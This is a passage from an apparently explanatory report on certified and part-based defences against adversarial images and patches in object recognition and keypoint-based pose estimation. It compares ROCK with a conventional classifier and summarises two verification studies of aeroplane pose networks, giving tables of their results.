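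Small windows make the network less accurate on ordinary images. With windows of 17 by 17 pixels, a network similar to ResNet roughly matches the ImageNet accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet. Small windows may reduce accuracy more for judging orientation than for recognition, since a window that small might show a car's headlight without showing where the headlight is on the car.

No defence can guarantee an orientation estimate that depends on a cue small enough for the patch to cover. If a patch can cover a mug's handle, for example, it can remove the only evidence of how the mug is turned, or replace it with a picture of something else. A system could still certify its estimate of the mug's upright axis, which the rest of the mug shows, but not of its rotation about that axis.

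### Checking how parts connect

Another defence uses the object's own parts. The system by Li and colleagues, called ROCK, recognises an object in four steps:

1. A segmentation network labels the parts of each possible kind of object, such as a bird's head and torso.
2. For each part, the system keeps the largest connected area and discards the rest.
3. It checks which parts touch and compares them with simple rules. A bird's head, for example, should touch its torso.
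4. It adds up the evidence for each matching rule, giving more weight to connections that are common in the training images, and chooses the kind of object with the highest total.

In one test, images created to fool a ResNet-50 were given to other networks. The table compares ROCK with ResNeXt-101, a conventional classifier, on three datasets.

| Dataset | ResNeXt-101 | ROCK |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and bodies | 69.9% | 98.5% |
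| Ten kinds of object | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| 125 kinds of object | 9.3% | 33.9% |

The comparison gives ROCK an advantage, because attacks made against one conventional classifier probably work better on another than on a segmentation network. Li and colleagues also designed five attacks specifically for ROCK, whose scoring step blocks ordinary gradients, and report that it was still more robust than conventional networks. This is better evidence but not proof, because U6DA shows that small changes to an image can mislead a segmentation network, and ROCK depends on one.

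The part rules could reject some planted evidence, such as a false bird's head in a corner of the image, because it wouldn't touch the torso. But if the false head were larger than the real one, step 2 would keep it and discard the real one. The rules also check only whether parts touch. A head facing backwards still touches the torso, so ROCK would need rules about angles and positions to detect that a part points the wrong way. ROCK hasn't been tested on orientation.

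### Guarantees for keypoint-based pose

The most direct guarantees for pose come from two studies of parked aeroplanes. Both use a network that produces a heat map for each of 23 keypoints and takes each map's peak as the keypoint's position. PnP then computes the pose. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, check the system in three steps:

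1. Choose the largest acceptable pose error, for example 10 degrees about each axis.
2. Approximate PnP by a linear formula and use it to work out how far each keypoint can move without exceeding that error.
3. Use a verification program to check that no permitted image moves a keypoint beyond its limit.

The permitted images are all the blends of one original photograph and several altered versions of it. In a blend, a vehicle in front of the aeroplane might be half transparent. When each altered version had one object covering part of the aeroplane, the method verified 42.2% of cases with two altered versions and 28.0% with four.

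Giving each keypoint its own limit makes the method overcautious. Suppose two keypoints are 100 pixels apart at the ends of a rod, and the rod's angle may be wrong by at most 0.1 radians. The keypoints can then move sideways as long as their movements differ by no more than 10 pixels. Separate limits guarantee this by allowing each keypoint to move at most 5 pixels, which rules out moving both 8 pixels in the same direction even though that wouldn't change the angle.

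Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check the keypoints together instead. Their program searches for a set of heat maps the network might produce that would put the keypoints in an unacceptable combination. If no such set exists, the network passes. The next table shows the share of cases verified when objects cover part of the aeroplane. For comparison, the last column shows how many passed a test on 100 random blends.

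| Allowed rotation error | Altered versions | Separate limits | Joint limits | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1 | 50.0% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 10 degrees | 4 | 31.0% | 51.6% | 100% |
| 5 degrees | 1 | 0% | 93.3% | 100% |
| 5 degrees | 4 | 0% | 46.8% | 100% |
| 1 degree | 1 | 0% | 6.2% | 76.3% |
| 1 degree | 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 67.9% |

An unverified case may still be safe, because the program checks a larger set of heat maps than the network can produce and may find a problem that could never occur. The random test, by contrast, can miss rare failures. The true share therefore lies between the last two columns. The network in this table is small, with about 657,000 parameters and input images of 64 by 64 pixels.

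The proof by Luo and Liu covers the positions of the keypoints but not the final pose, because the limits still come from a linear approximation of PnP. The 2024 study tested that approximation by moving keypoints to the edges of their limits. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the pose stayed within bounds in 99.9% of samples, which supports the approximation but doesn't prove it. The study's method also assumes that each heat map has a single peak and is symmetric around it, which Luo and colleagues found to be roughly true in their data.

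Neither guarantee covers an attack like U6DA or an optimised patch. Blending a photograph with four altered versions varies only four numbers, whereas a patch of just 3 by 3 pixels gives an attacker 27 colour values to choose. U6DA can adjust all 921,600 values in a LINEMOD image by up to 16 levels each. The brightness changes that Luo and colleagues verified were no larger than 2 levels and shifted every pixel by the same amount. Their method also doesn't cover movement of the object or the camera. The verified results therefore apply only to the particular people, vehicles and lighting changes in the test.
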